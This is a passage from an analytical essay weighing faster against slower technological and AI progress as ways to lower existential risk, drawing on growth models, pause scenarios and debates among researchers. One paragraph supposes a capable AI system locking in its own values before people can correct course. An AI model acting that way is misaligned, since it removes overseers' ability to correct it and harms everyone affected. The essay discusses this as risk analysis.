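Even so, 0.7 points is a small improvement when the chance of catastrophe is 35%. Most of the risk in the illustration comes after the peak, because the hazard rate declines so slowly. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The 25 years before the peak contribute about 0.03 to a cumulative risk of about 0.43.

The planner's impatience makes far more difference than a ten-year leap. In the model, halving the discount rate would eventually double v and lower the hazard rate at any given level of technology by about 43%. Wealth alone would achieve the same reduction only once technology was 16 times as advanced, which takes nearly 140 years at 2% growth. If the model is right, persuading governments to care about later generations might do more for humanity's survival than persuading laboratories to work faster.

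Growth still has to continue, because a society with the planner's preferences won't pay for enough safety if it stops getting richer. Growth can also be too slow. With the values in the illustration, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, it would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

Expected growth can also improve safety before it arrives, because a planner who foresees a richer future has more to lose and so more reason to be strict today. This can make acceleration more useful than in the first model, where its only benefit was to shorten the time spent at each level.

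In the illustration, the planner unrealistically gives up nothing for safety until the hazard rate peaks. Real governments already pay for safety and restrict dangerous research while many people believe that risk is still rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that a small change to the hazard function would remove the unrealistic delay without affecting how risk behaves in the long run.

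### The claim after 2024

In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that concern for humanity's long-term survival should typically favour faster technological development, and that acceleration would typically raise risk only if policy failed badly enough or the acceleration itself added enough danger. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the rate of technology growth that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they have to trade wealth against safety.

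The newer claim leaves more room for the possibility that progress is too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the paper's explanation. If experiments are more dangerous when done in quicker succession, faster growth adds transition risk while it removes state risk. The best growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

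Web Smith concludes that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. But a best rate of progress above zero only rules out stopping for ever. In the arrival model, too, the best speed could be well above zero and still lower than the society's current speed. Deciding whether today's progress is too slow requires knowing the best rate, which depends on how much danger already exists and how much haste adds to it.

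The revised claim does count against studies that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say a growing literature assumes this when weighing the benefits of technology against the danger. Without that assumption, the comparison has to include the risk of stagnation as well as the risk of developing technology.

### Is there good reason to expect risk to fall?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that risk will fall as the time of perils hypothesis requires. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis but does not accept it. He was responding to the 2020 version of the argument, in which the hazard rate depended on consumption and safety spending. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology rather than from consumption. Consuming less,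 for example, would do little to stop someone from learning to design a plague.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands the criticism. It allows technology to raise the hazard rate directly, through the term A^α. But society can still lower the hazard rate by giving up consumption, and because β is larger than α, it can always lower the rate by more than new technology raises it. They defend the assumption that β is larger than α by arguing that catastrophe would otherwise be unavoidable, so the pace of growth would make no difference. That may be a good reason to act as if the assumption were true, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

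The early critics of the 2020 model accepted a similar wager if growth is more or less inevitable and either always raises risk or always lowers it, but nobody knows which. If growth always raises risk, humanity is doomed at any pace, so people might as well assume that it lowers risk and speed it up. But the critics doubted that the effect would stay the same over time. Growth might be dangerous for the next fifty years and protective afterwards, or the reverse.

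They also doubted that a few fixed exponents could describe how danger depends on technology and safety spending. If today's safety technologies are weak compared with later ones, for example, estimates based on the present would make the future look more hopeless than it is. The path of risk will depend on which technologies arrive, in what order, and how well institutions handle them. The critics did see some value in the model, because it shows that a time of perils can follow from a few fairly simple assumptions about wealth and safety, without many specific predictions about future inventions.

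One commenter on the 2019 post considered how much danger would remain if growth stopped now. The commenter started from Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% chance of existential catastrophe from human activities in the next century. Most of that chance comes from technologies that don't exist yet. After removing or reducing the risks from those technologies, the commenter put the risk over a century without growth at between 0.3% and 4%.

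In reply, a defender of the model pointed out that Ord's figure already includes the dangers he expects later in the century. The defender suggested, for illustration, that the current hazard rate might be 1% per century, mostly from existing nuclear arsenals and an unstable climate, and that stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%. This answers the objection that stagnation would be much safer than the present. But 1% per century is a tenth of the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration. If the hazard rate during a pause were 0.8% per century, waiting ten years would lower the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. The case against permanent stagnation would still hold, but there would be little reason to avoid a short delay.

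In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter suggests that humanity may now be at the foot of a very high peak in risk. If the danger at each level of technology is fixed, even a very high peak is a reason to cross quickly. It may also be a reason to prepare first, if preparation would lower the peak. The commenter proposes spending a larger share of resources on safety at the same rate of growth, which would lower the peak instead of crossing it faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would agree that this helps, since the planner in their model does the same. They also accept that choosing which technologies to speed up may be safer than speeding up all of them.

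### Governments that do not plan for the world

The planner in the second model chooses for the whole of humanity. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that this assumption, in the 2020 version, removes nearly all the problem. A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals, and would have learned enough from earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19. Real governments and companies take dangerous steps because they fear that a rival will get ahead, and because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Wealth may not change this, because a rich country can fear conquest as much as a poor one.

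A defender of the paper replied that impatience does more harm than rivalry. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, it might pay ten times as much for a given reduction in existential risk. If it cared only about its own citizens but didn't discount the future, it might pay many orders of magnitude more. Shulman answered that concern for the distant future can make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists called for a pre-emptive war because they feared a lasting totalitarian regime. If Shulman is right, persuading governments to be more patient might improve safety much less than the discount-rate calculation implies.

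Work on competition between AI companies gives some support to his point about wealth. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that compete to build AI with general abilities comparable to a human's. When the market is large enough, firms race even though success has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date closer, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. So when firms compete, more wealth doesn't reliably increase safety, even if each firm understands the danger.

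Governments may also underinvest in safety even without an arms race. A May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) discusses two reasons: each country bears the cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the world, and most of those who would benefit haven't been born yet. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can discount future generations heavily and still bring risk down, as long as γ is above 1. But the planner counts the benefits to people everywhere, which no national government is responsible for doing.

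*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another reason the curve might never turn downward. A very capable AI system might lock in values before people realise that rising consumption is increasing the risk. The system might then underestimate the danger, and society might never take the measures that would have lowered it. Getting rich sooner wouldn't help in that case, because nobody would be able to spend the wealth on safety.

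The planner also knows how dangerous each level of technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop the assumption that risks are known. In their model, a firm learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, expansion is irreversible, and the firm may care less than society about the harm. They find that society gets the best guarantee against the worst case when a regulator limits how fast the firm can expand and adjusts the limit as evidence comes in. Learning by expansion partly supports the case for speed, because people discover some facts about a technology only by using it. But a firm that expands too far can't go back after it learns that the technology is dangerous.

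Part of the case for speed holds even if planning is poor, because the first model needs no planner. Even a careless and divided world would be safer if it spent less time at each dangerous level, provided that its behaviour at each level stayed the same and its hazard rate eventually fell far enough. But such a world lacks the second model's reason for expecting that fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures, but they have no measure of how extreme today's failures are. Shulman would say that they are already extreme.

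### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for speed is strongest when people learn nothing useful from extra time. In the 18-month scenario of AI development described earlier, Gan finds that permanently cutting the share of computing power a lab devotes to capability research always raises the risk of catastrophe if safety research produces no knowledge or almost none. This is because the cut makes the lab spend longer with each dangerous system.

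One rule that Gan tests sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves 7.7% for capability research instead of 50% and stretches the 18 months to 30. Gan finds that if the safety research is useless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another proposal would make the lab do its research with nine-month-old AI models instead of its newest ones. When the lag is adjusted so that this rule also adds a year of delay, it raises the probability by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

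In Gan's model, a temporary pause can instead lower the risk. If the lab stops for a year at the beginning, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so the lab later passes through the more dangerous stages faster. The year of waiting adds about 0.03 to the cumulative risk, and the faster passage removes about 0.20. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the system that keeps running during the pause is by then too dangerous. An early pause might also raise the risk if rapid catching up made each step more dangerous, which the model leaves out.

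Gan repeats the comparison with ten versions of safety research that does produce knowledge. Minimum shares for customers and safety research raised the risk when the research was useless, but in these versions they lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points.

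## The case for slowness: understanding a new danger takes time

Delay helps only if people use the time to reduce a coming danger. Those who favour slowness must therefore show that extra years would lower the risk and that the world could get through those years fairly safely. Bostrom gave a general argument of this kind in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*.

### Bostrom's lever

Bostrom imagines a lever that changes the pace of large historical developments, such as new technologies and political upheavals, but leaves people talking, working and raising children at the usual speed. If someone used it to slow these developments, more generations would live and die before one era gave way to the next.

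Whether to speed up or slow down depends on the kind of danger. A world that mostly faces state risks should speed up if it can realistically hope to reach an era when those risks are much lower. A world that mostly faces a transition risk gains little from haste, because crossing a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. It should slow down if people would use the time to make the transition safer.

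Bostrom thinks transition risk matters more than state risk at present. If technology stood still for ten years, he thinks a catastrophe in that time would be very unlikely, whereas ten more years of preparation might make later transitions considerably safer. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of the transition by more than about one percentage point.

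He applies the argument to computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, he concludes that faster hardware is probably harmful because it brings advanced AI closer and lets developers build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works.

Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the notes summarise, thinks Bostrom may underrate state risk. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation. Some stage between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely hard to get past. If that stage still lies ahead of humanity, runaway AI is unlikely to be the obstacle, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. The danger would then probably come before advanced AI, perhaps from something nobody has thought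 of, which would give humanity a reason to hurry.

This argument is much weaker if the hard stage was an early one, such as the origin of life. One reader of the notes thought this more likely, because the known dangers, even combined, don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and never leave their planet.

Bostrom's thought experiment also leaves open what happens to research. If thinking about dangers is part of everyday life, slower technological progress gives people more time to think about each invention. But much research depends on the technology of its time. Nobody could study bacteria before microscopes existed, and pulling the lever towards slow in 1500 would have delayed microscopes too.

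### Research that has to go step by step

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, published a year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a reason to think that AI safety research would not keep up with faster development. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it improves itself.

Yudkowsky assumes that humanity's future depends on whether friendly or unfriendly AI comes first. He thinks friendly AI requires a long series of insights, and that extra researchers do little to speed up this work because each insight depends on the ones before it. Unfriendly AI is easier to assemble from pieces that separate teams build at the same time, and its developers probably benefit more from computing power.

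Economic growth brings more people and computers to both safety research and work on unfriendly AI. Work on unfriendly AI benefits more from them, so growth moves the deadline closer by more than it speeds up safety research. Yudkowsky would therefore have preferred a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

He anticipated the objection that growth gives people more money to donate to safety research, and answered that it also gives the rest of the AI field more money. Growth may also produce more geniuses, but he thought many of them would work on unfriendly AI. He wanted to know whether someone worried about AI should take or pass up chances to help the economy grow. He did not propose that anyone try to slow the world economy, which he thought would be risky and have little effect.

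### Grace, Cotton-Barratt and Christiano reply

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth divides a piece of research among fewer people, not more. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that several would have shared, without being replaced by a beginner halfway through. A self-driving car, for instance, gives a researcher back the hours spent in traffic, which leaves time for more research in the same number of years.

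Grace's argument works only if growth speeds up thinking as well as chores. A researcher who saves an hour a day might think for seven hours instead of six, a gain of about 17%, but the length of the day limits this gain. Beyond that limit, growth helps only if better tools make each hour of thought more productive. She noted that someone might deny that growth speeds up thinking and preparation, but said the denial was not obviously true and would be a different argument from Yudkowsky's.

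Owen Cotton-Barratt doubted that step-by-step work is so hard to divide among researchers. Institutions such as peer review already let many mathematicians build on one another's results, and these mathematicians have opened up new areas fairly quickly. He also suspected that a richer society would spend a larger share of its effort on safety, because safety research is a luxury in the short term, while AI development pays for itself. If he is right, economic growth could speed up safety research more than it speeds up AI development.

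Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, thought the whole effect was too small to matter. He listed five claims that Yudkowsky's argument needs:

- The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly.
- Advanced AI is coming soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- Success depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals can stay stable.
- The main difficulty in finding that theory is the number of steps that have to follow one another.
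- A 1% rise in economic activity noticeably changes how researchers divide the work.

Christiano gave each of these claims at most an even chance of being true, and gave all five together less than 1%. He guessed that even if they were all true, a 1% boost to the economy for one year would make the future about 0.002% worse. Multiplying the two figures gives a loss of at most 0.00002%. He thought the reduction in the total risk of war would outweigh this by several orders of magnitude.

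His own case for growth is that it speeds up what people are trying to do more than what happens to them. Education, science and government improve sooner, while wars, accidents and natural disasters don't become more frequent to the same degree, so fewer of them happen before the world reaches any given stage of technology. As long as people are mostly trying to do good things, the world arrives at each stage in better condition.

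Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by describing one route to it as a long list of necessary steps. Before the moon landing, a sceptic could have listed many supposedly necessary steps. Some would have proved unnecessary, and the list would have left out other routes to the moon. Such lists also tend to treat the steps as independent, although success at the earlier steps often makes the later ones more likely. The sceptic also rarely applies the same method to the opposite conclusion.

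He also gave his own odds in favour of three claims. They were between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that friendly AI needs more sequential work, and at least 10 to 1 that growth affects the outcome through AI. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives roughly a half to two-thirds, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

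Yudkowsky admitted that the main weakness of his argument was that growth has many other good effects, which might together outweigh the harm. Christiano replied that the positive case for growth doesn't depend on one detailed story about the future, so nobody could break it into parts in the same way. Yudkowsky then asked him for at least one concrete scenario in which faster growth would lead to safer AI. He also said the debate had made him doubt his own conclusion, though he had not given it up.

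Christiano's figure of 0.00002% concerns the size of the effect, not its direction. It gives an ordinary citizen good reason to ignore how economic growth affects AI safety, but it has much less bearing on a proposal to slow AI itself, which might change the date of its arrival by years.

### What happens to safety research when development slows

Another commenter, Wei Dai, defended Yudkowsky's conclusion with a numerical example. Suppose that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that developers currently do 10 units a year and safety researchers do 1. Without economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth increases both kinds of work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35.

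But growth makes no difference to how much safety work is finished by then. Developers do ten times as much work as safety researchers in either case, so when developers reach 1,000 units, safety researchers have done 100 of the 2,000 they need. If both kinds of work slow down by the same proportion, developers reach 1,000 units 65 years later, with no more safety work done. At a state risk of 0.1% a year, those 65 years would lower the world's chance of survival by about 6%.

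Dai still preferred slow growth, because a longer wait leaves more time for something else to change the ratio. Yudkowsky suggested that the movement of people concerned about AI might change it, since the movement was growing faster than the economy. Cotton-Barratt thought this might be the strongest single argument against growth, but said it depends on how much economic growth speeds up the movement. He guessed that growth does speed it up, but less than proportionally.

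His question can be put into a formula. Suppose that development runs at v times its present speed and safety research at v^ε times its present speed. The number ε, which economists would call an elasticity, measures how closely safety research follows development. A dangerous technology that would have taken T years to arrive now takes T/v, so the amount of safety research finished by then is proportional to

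v^ε × T/v = T·v^(ε−1).

If ε is 0, the amount of safety research depends only on how much time passes, and halving the speed of development doubles the research done before the danger arrives. If ε is 1, speed makes no difference. If ε is above 1, as Cotton-Barratt's point about luxuries implies, slowing down leaves the world less prepared.

Suppose a dangerous step is due in 20 years. It carries a 20% risk today, and every 20 years of research at the present pace halve that risk. State risk is 0.1% a year until the step. At the present speed, the society takes the step at a 10% risk and has an 88.2% chance of survival. At half speed, it takes the step after 40 years, with these results:

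| Effect of half speed on safety research | ε | Research done, in years at the present pace | Risk of the step | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 40 | 5.0% | 91.3% |
| Slows by 29% | 0.5 | 28 | 7.5% | 88.9% |
| Slows by half | 1 | 20 | 10.0% | 86.5% |

Going at half speed improves the chance of survival only if ε is below about 0.63. Two people who agree about every danger in this example could still disagree about the pace if one thinks understanding comes with years of experience and the other thinks it comes with better tools.

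The number of researchers matters too, but its effect depends on how they are funded. If their funding depends on growth, slowing down means having fewer researchers. If a government or a donor funds them whatever the state of the economy, their work continues while development slows, and ε is closer to 0.

### Pacing AI when nobody knows how well research works

In Gan's model of AI development, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger of every later system by e^(−S). Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how much knowledge the research produces.

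In the main scenario, the progress of safety research depends largely on how much time passes. With its usual share of computing power, safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month throughout the 18 months, while capability research becomes 28 times as fast. Half of the safety learning would happen even with no dedicated computing power, for instance from studying systems the lab has already released. Raising the share for safety research from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

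Gan's rule for when to pause is a version of the stopping rule for a single step. A short pause lowers total risk if

mA > w,

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current system while development stands still. The product mA is the future danger that a month of learning removes, and w is the danger of waiting for that month.

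At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. The benefit shrinks as the systems become more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. After month 15.9, another month of waiting does more harm than good. This cutoff moves to month 16.7 if the lab shifts its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

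By the same rule, an early pause doesn't have to achieve much. At the start, a pause lowers risk if a month of research removes more than about 0.17% of later hazard, which is a fiftieth of the rate in the scenario. If the total danger from AI were 5% instead of 75%, and other state risks added 0.1% a year, the required rate would still be only about 0.33% a month.

Waiting early adds so little danger because three-quarters of the danger in the scenario comes in the last three months. If the danger were spread evenly over the 18 months, and half of it came from running the current system, research would have to remove about 2.8% of the later danger each month to justify a pause. A society already in serious danger from its current AI needs much better research to justify one.

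The regulator in the model promises to cap the monthly hazard at about 5% for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival take the lead.

With no safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

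Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The lab spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and get no services for the first 30 months. Gan doesn't settle whether any rule would work for productivity between 57% and 69%.

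These thresholds stay the same when Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, 10% or 5% and lowers the ceiling with it. They are much more sensitive to how productive research is. The rule that slows the lab whenever it reaches the ceiling delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In either case, a regulator who had promised to keep to the ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year would have to break one of those promises.

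Gan's pause stops development but lets safety research continue, so it is more useful than the general slowdown in Dai's example, which slows both. But the regulator has to be able to tell safety research from development, and Gan, following the AI Futures Project, expects that to be difficult.

### What AI can speed up

Better AI may also make safety research faster. Gan cites a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who believes that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could a few years earlier. Gan finds this encouraging but notes that it gives regulators no figure to work with. An August 2026 paper by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues makes a bolder claim in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend.

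If AI can do most safety research, then research will speed up along with development, and ε will be closer to 1. Slowing both would achieve less than Yudkowsky expected in 2013, when people had to do all the thinking. But understanding a danger involves more than correcting known failures. It also requires finding failures nobody has looked for and checking that a correction still works in a more capable system.

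Other work can't go much faster however good the tools are. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. The trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus in their ordinary lives. Laws take time because legislators have to consult people and win votes, and regulators find out whether a rule works only when cases arise under it.

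Even a small amount of such work can hold up the rest. Suppose a safety project needs a year of analysis followed by a year-long trial, and a dangerous AI system is two years away, so the project would finish just in time. AI then makes the analysis and the system's development ten times faster, but the trial still takes a year. The project now takes 1.1 years, while the system arrives in about ten weeks. The project is nearly twice as fast as before, but it finishes almost a year too late.

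Development has slow parts as well. Companies have to build data centres, power stations and chip factories. If this construction limits the pace of development, faster software would bring the dangerous system forward by less than the example suggests, and safety research might keep up. The case for slowing AI is therefore strongest when progress comes mainly from software and protection depends on trials, laws and institutions.

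### When nobody yet knows what to study

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes early caution look less useful. While a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. If early researchers don't know what the danger will look like, extra years before it appears may be largely wasted. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, but people may not know what being ready requires until the systems are much closer.

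The timing of a slowdown can matter more than its length. Suppose a dangerous technology is 50 years away at the present pace, and researchers can usefully study it only in the last ten of those years. If society moved at half speed throughout, the technology would arrive after 100 years and researchers would have 20 years to study it. If society kept to full speed for 40 years and then halved its speed, researchers would still have 20 years, but the technology would arrive after 60, so society would face 40 fewer years of state risk.

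Cotton-Barratt accounts for the problem of early ignorance, which he calls "nearsightedness". In 2015, he asked five researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how much more relevant present work would be to AI due within 20 years than to AI due 20 to 70 years away. Their answers ranged from half as relevant to three times as relevant, with a median of one and a half times. By the median estimate, early work loses about a third of its relevance. But these were guesses by five people who worked on such questions.

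Some early work doesn't require a detailed picture of the danger. Cotton-Barratt cites Ord's argument that people should first work out which direction to take and recruit more researchers, and leave most work on specific problems until later. Training a generation of researchers takes decades, so a field that waited until the danger was clear would have too few. If Yudkowsky is right that each insight has to build on the last, a field that started late also couldn't make up for the lost years by adding researchers.

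In Gan's main scenario, a year-long pause devoted to safety works best at the very start, where it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The start is still the best time if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, because knowledge gained early protects people from every system that follows. If instead half of that knowledge becomes useless as the systems change, the best time moves to about month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible. Waiting much longer is worthwhile only if both things happen. The best time to begin is then month 9.2, and the pause reduces the probability of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% if it begins at once.

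Waiting for better information can also leave very little time to act. For a case where productivity rises and knowledge fades, Gan considers a ceiling of 0.15 on the monthly hazard, about three times the ceiling in the main scenario. A year-long pause can keep the hazard below 0.15 only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8, so a regulator who waited for the danger to become clear would have about ten weeks to stop development. If the pause begins earlier, too little of what researchers learn still applies to the final systems. If it begins later, the hazard has already passed the ceiling.

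## The case for changing the order of technologies rather than their overall speed

The cases for speed and for slowness both assume that the overall pace of technology matters a great deal to humanity's chances. Christiano defended economic growth in the exchange with Yudkowsky, but he thinks the pace matters much less than either side supposes. In *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), he argued that speeding up gets humanity to its destination sooner but does little to change what that destination is, an argument he developed further in 2014.

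### Arriving sooner at the same place

Christiano doubts that the benefits of past progress tell us much about the distant future. He accepts that each generation has generally lived better than the one before, which people often cite as a reason to expect further progress to be good. Better technology explains this pattern, because it improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them to invent more. But growth has physical limits. At 2% a year, an economy would grow about 10⁸⁶-fold in ten thousand years. The galaxy contains something like 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to support a billion billion times as much activity as the whole world does today. Progress must level off long before then, and the people who live afterwards will hardly care whether it levelled off a century earlier or later.

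Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have a much better nineteenth century, but everything after it would be the same, only a hundred years sooner. He agrees that faster progress would greatly benefit the next few generations, but thinks it would benefit their distant descendants only if it also made humanity more likely to survive.

Christiano thinks faster progress reduces risk only slightly, because people create most of the dangers themselves. It brings solutions sooner, but it also brings problems sooner at almost the same rate. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions don't come sooner when progress is faster, but he put the chance of a decisive event from outside, including contact with aliens, at less than 0.01% a year. A commenter replied that if progress continued for another thousand years, this would add up to a 10% chance. That is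 a good reason to prepare for such events, but speeding up progress by a year would still remove only one year's share of the risk.

Christiano also answers the argument that wealth brings safety. A society may well become safer as it gets richer, but at any stage of development it is equally rich whether it got there quickly or slowly.

The weak point in his argument is human-made state risk. He wrote that people could barely do permanent damage yet, except perhaps through climate change or a particularly bad nuclear war. If existing dangers instead pose a risk of 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a ten-year lead could raise the chance of survival by up to one percentage point.

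He suggested that changing how fast people create problems relative to how fast they solve them was about ten times as important as changing the overall pace.

### When speed cancels out

A similar result holds for transition risk in Jones's "Russian roulette" model. If a hundred experiments lie ahead and each has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving them all, whether they take a century or a decade.

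Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). If society moves v times as fast, the hazard rate at each level of technology is v^ζ times as high, but society spends only 1/v as long there. The total risk of that stretch is therefore multiplied by

v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Total risk at double speed |
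|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | falls by 29% |
| 1 | twice as high | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | rises by 41% |
| 2 | four times as high | doubles |

A ζ of 0 describes pure state risk, and a ζ of 1 describes Russian roulette. If policy doesn't respond, acceleration lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1.

ζ depends on whether experiments become more dangerous when people do them closer together. It will be high if people start the next experiment before they have learned from the last one, or if the same few inspectors have to cover twice as many laboratories. Two accidents in the same month might also overwhelm hospitals that could have handled them a year apart. In the arrival model, ζ is 2 for technological obstacles if the chance of failing an obstacle is inversely proportional to the time available for study.

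ζ will be low if something other than the number of inventions limits the danger. If only a few groups in the world want to cause a catastrophe, and each can attempt one attack a year, doubling the number of new weapons that year won't double the number of attacks.

Most societies also face state risk, which makes speed more attractive. In the arrival model example, calendar obstacles contributed 0.10 to the cumulative risk and technological ones 0.15. Going slightly faster would then improve survival if ζ for the technological obstacles was below about 1.67.

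Policy can also respond to haste. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives up more consumption when faster progress makes each year more dangerous. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk whenever

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the values in their illustration, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula understates how much a society must spend to guard against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people from every relevant experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

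When all the danger comes from taking new steps, stopping completely is the safest course, even if ζ is below 1 and speeding up is safer than slowing down. A society that slows down still carries out every experiment eventually, including the later ones it would avoid by stopping permanently.

### When some things speed up and others do not

These results assume that the order of technologies stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's earlier example, in which the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor, shows what can happen when it changes. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k while the safety factor keeps to its own schedule of (1 + t)^−2, the cumulative risk is

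∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt,

which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. At k = 0.9 it is 10, and the chance of survival is less than one in 20,000. If k is 1 or more, the cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving indefinitely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner vary only the growth of technology, but the same formula also gives the effect of changing the speed of protection. The table starts from k = 0.5.

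| What changes speed | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 14% |
| Technology goes twice as fast | 2.57 | 8% |
| Technology goes half as fast | 1.62 | 20% |
| Both go twice as fast | 1.00 | 37% |
| Protection improves twice as fast | 0.81 | 44% |

Doubling the speed of everything is a large improvement, as the case for speed predicts, but doubling the speed of technology alone makes matters worse. A government that tries to accelerate everything might speed up only technology, because clinical trials, laws and international agreements are hard to hurry.

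The table also shows that halving the speed of technology gives society the same protection at each level of technology as doubling the speed of protection. But with faster protection, society goes through those levels in half the time, so it faces half the cumulative risk. If people can speed up protection, this example gives them a reason to prefer that to slowing everything else down.

### Differential technological development

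In his original 2002 argument for changing the order of technologies, Bostrom said that people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal (reprinted in Nielsen 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). But he thought people could affect how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps which came first. This was the basis of differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

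The idea of countering one technology with another is much older. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces it to the Mohists, a school of ancient Chinese thinkers who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught cities how to withstand a siege.

Sandberg explains that even if humanity eventually invents everything important that it can, the order could matter because it affects whether people have protection when they need it. As far as he can see, vaccines did not have to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. Similarly, if space rockets had come well before nuclear weapons, people might have settled on other planets by the time a nuclear war became possible.

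In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into advice for governments and research funders. They distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as when researchers build a weakness into a pathogen they are studying. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. For example, a vaccine that doesn't rely on a spreading virus could replace the self-spreading vaccines that some researchers have proposed for wild animals.

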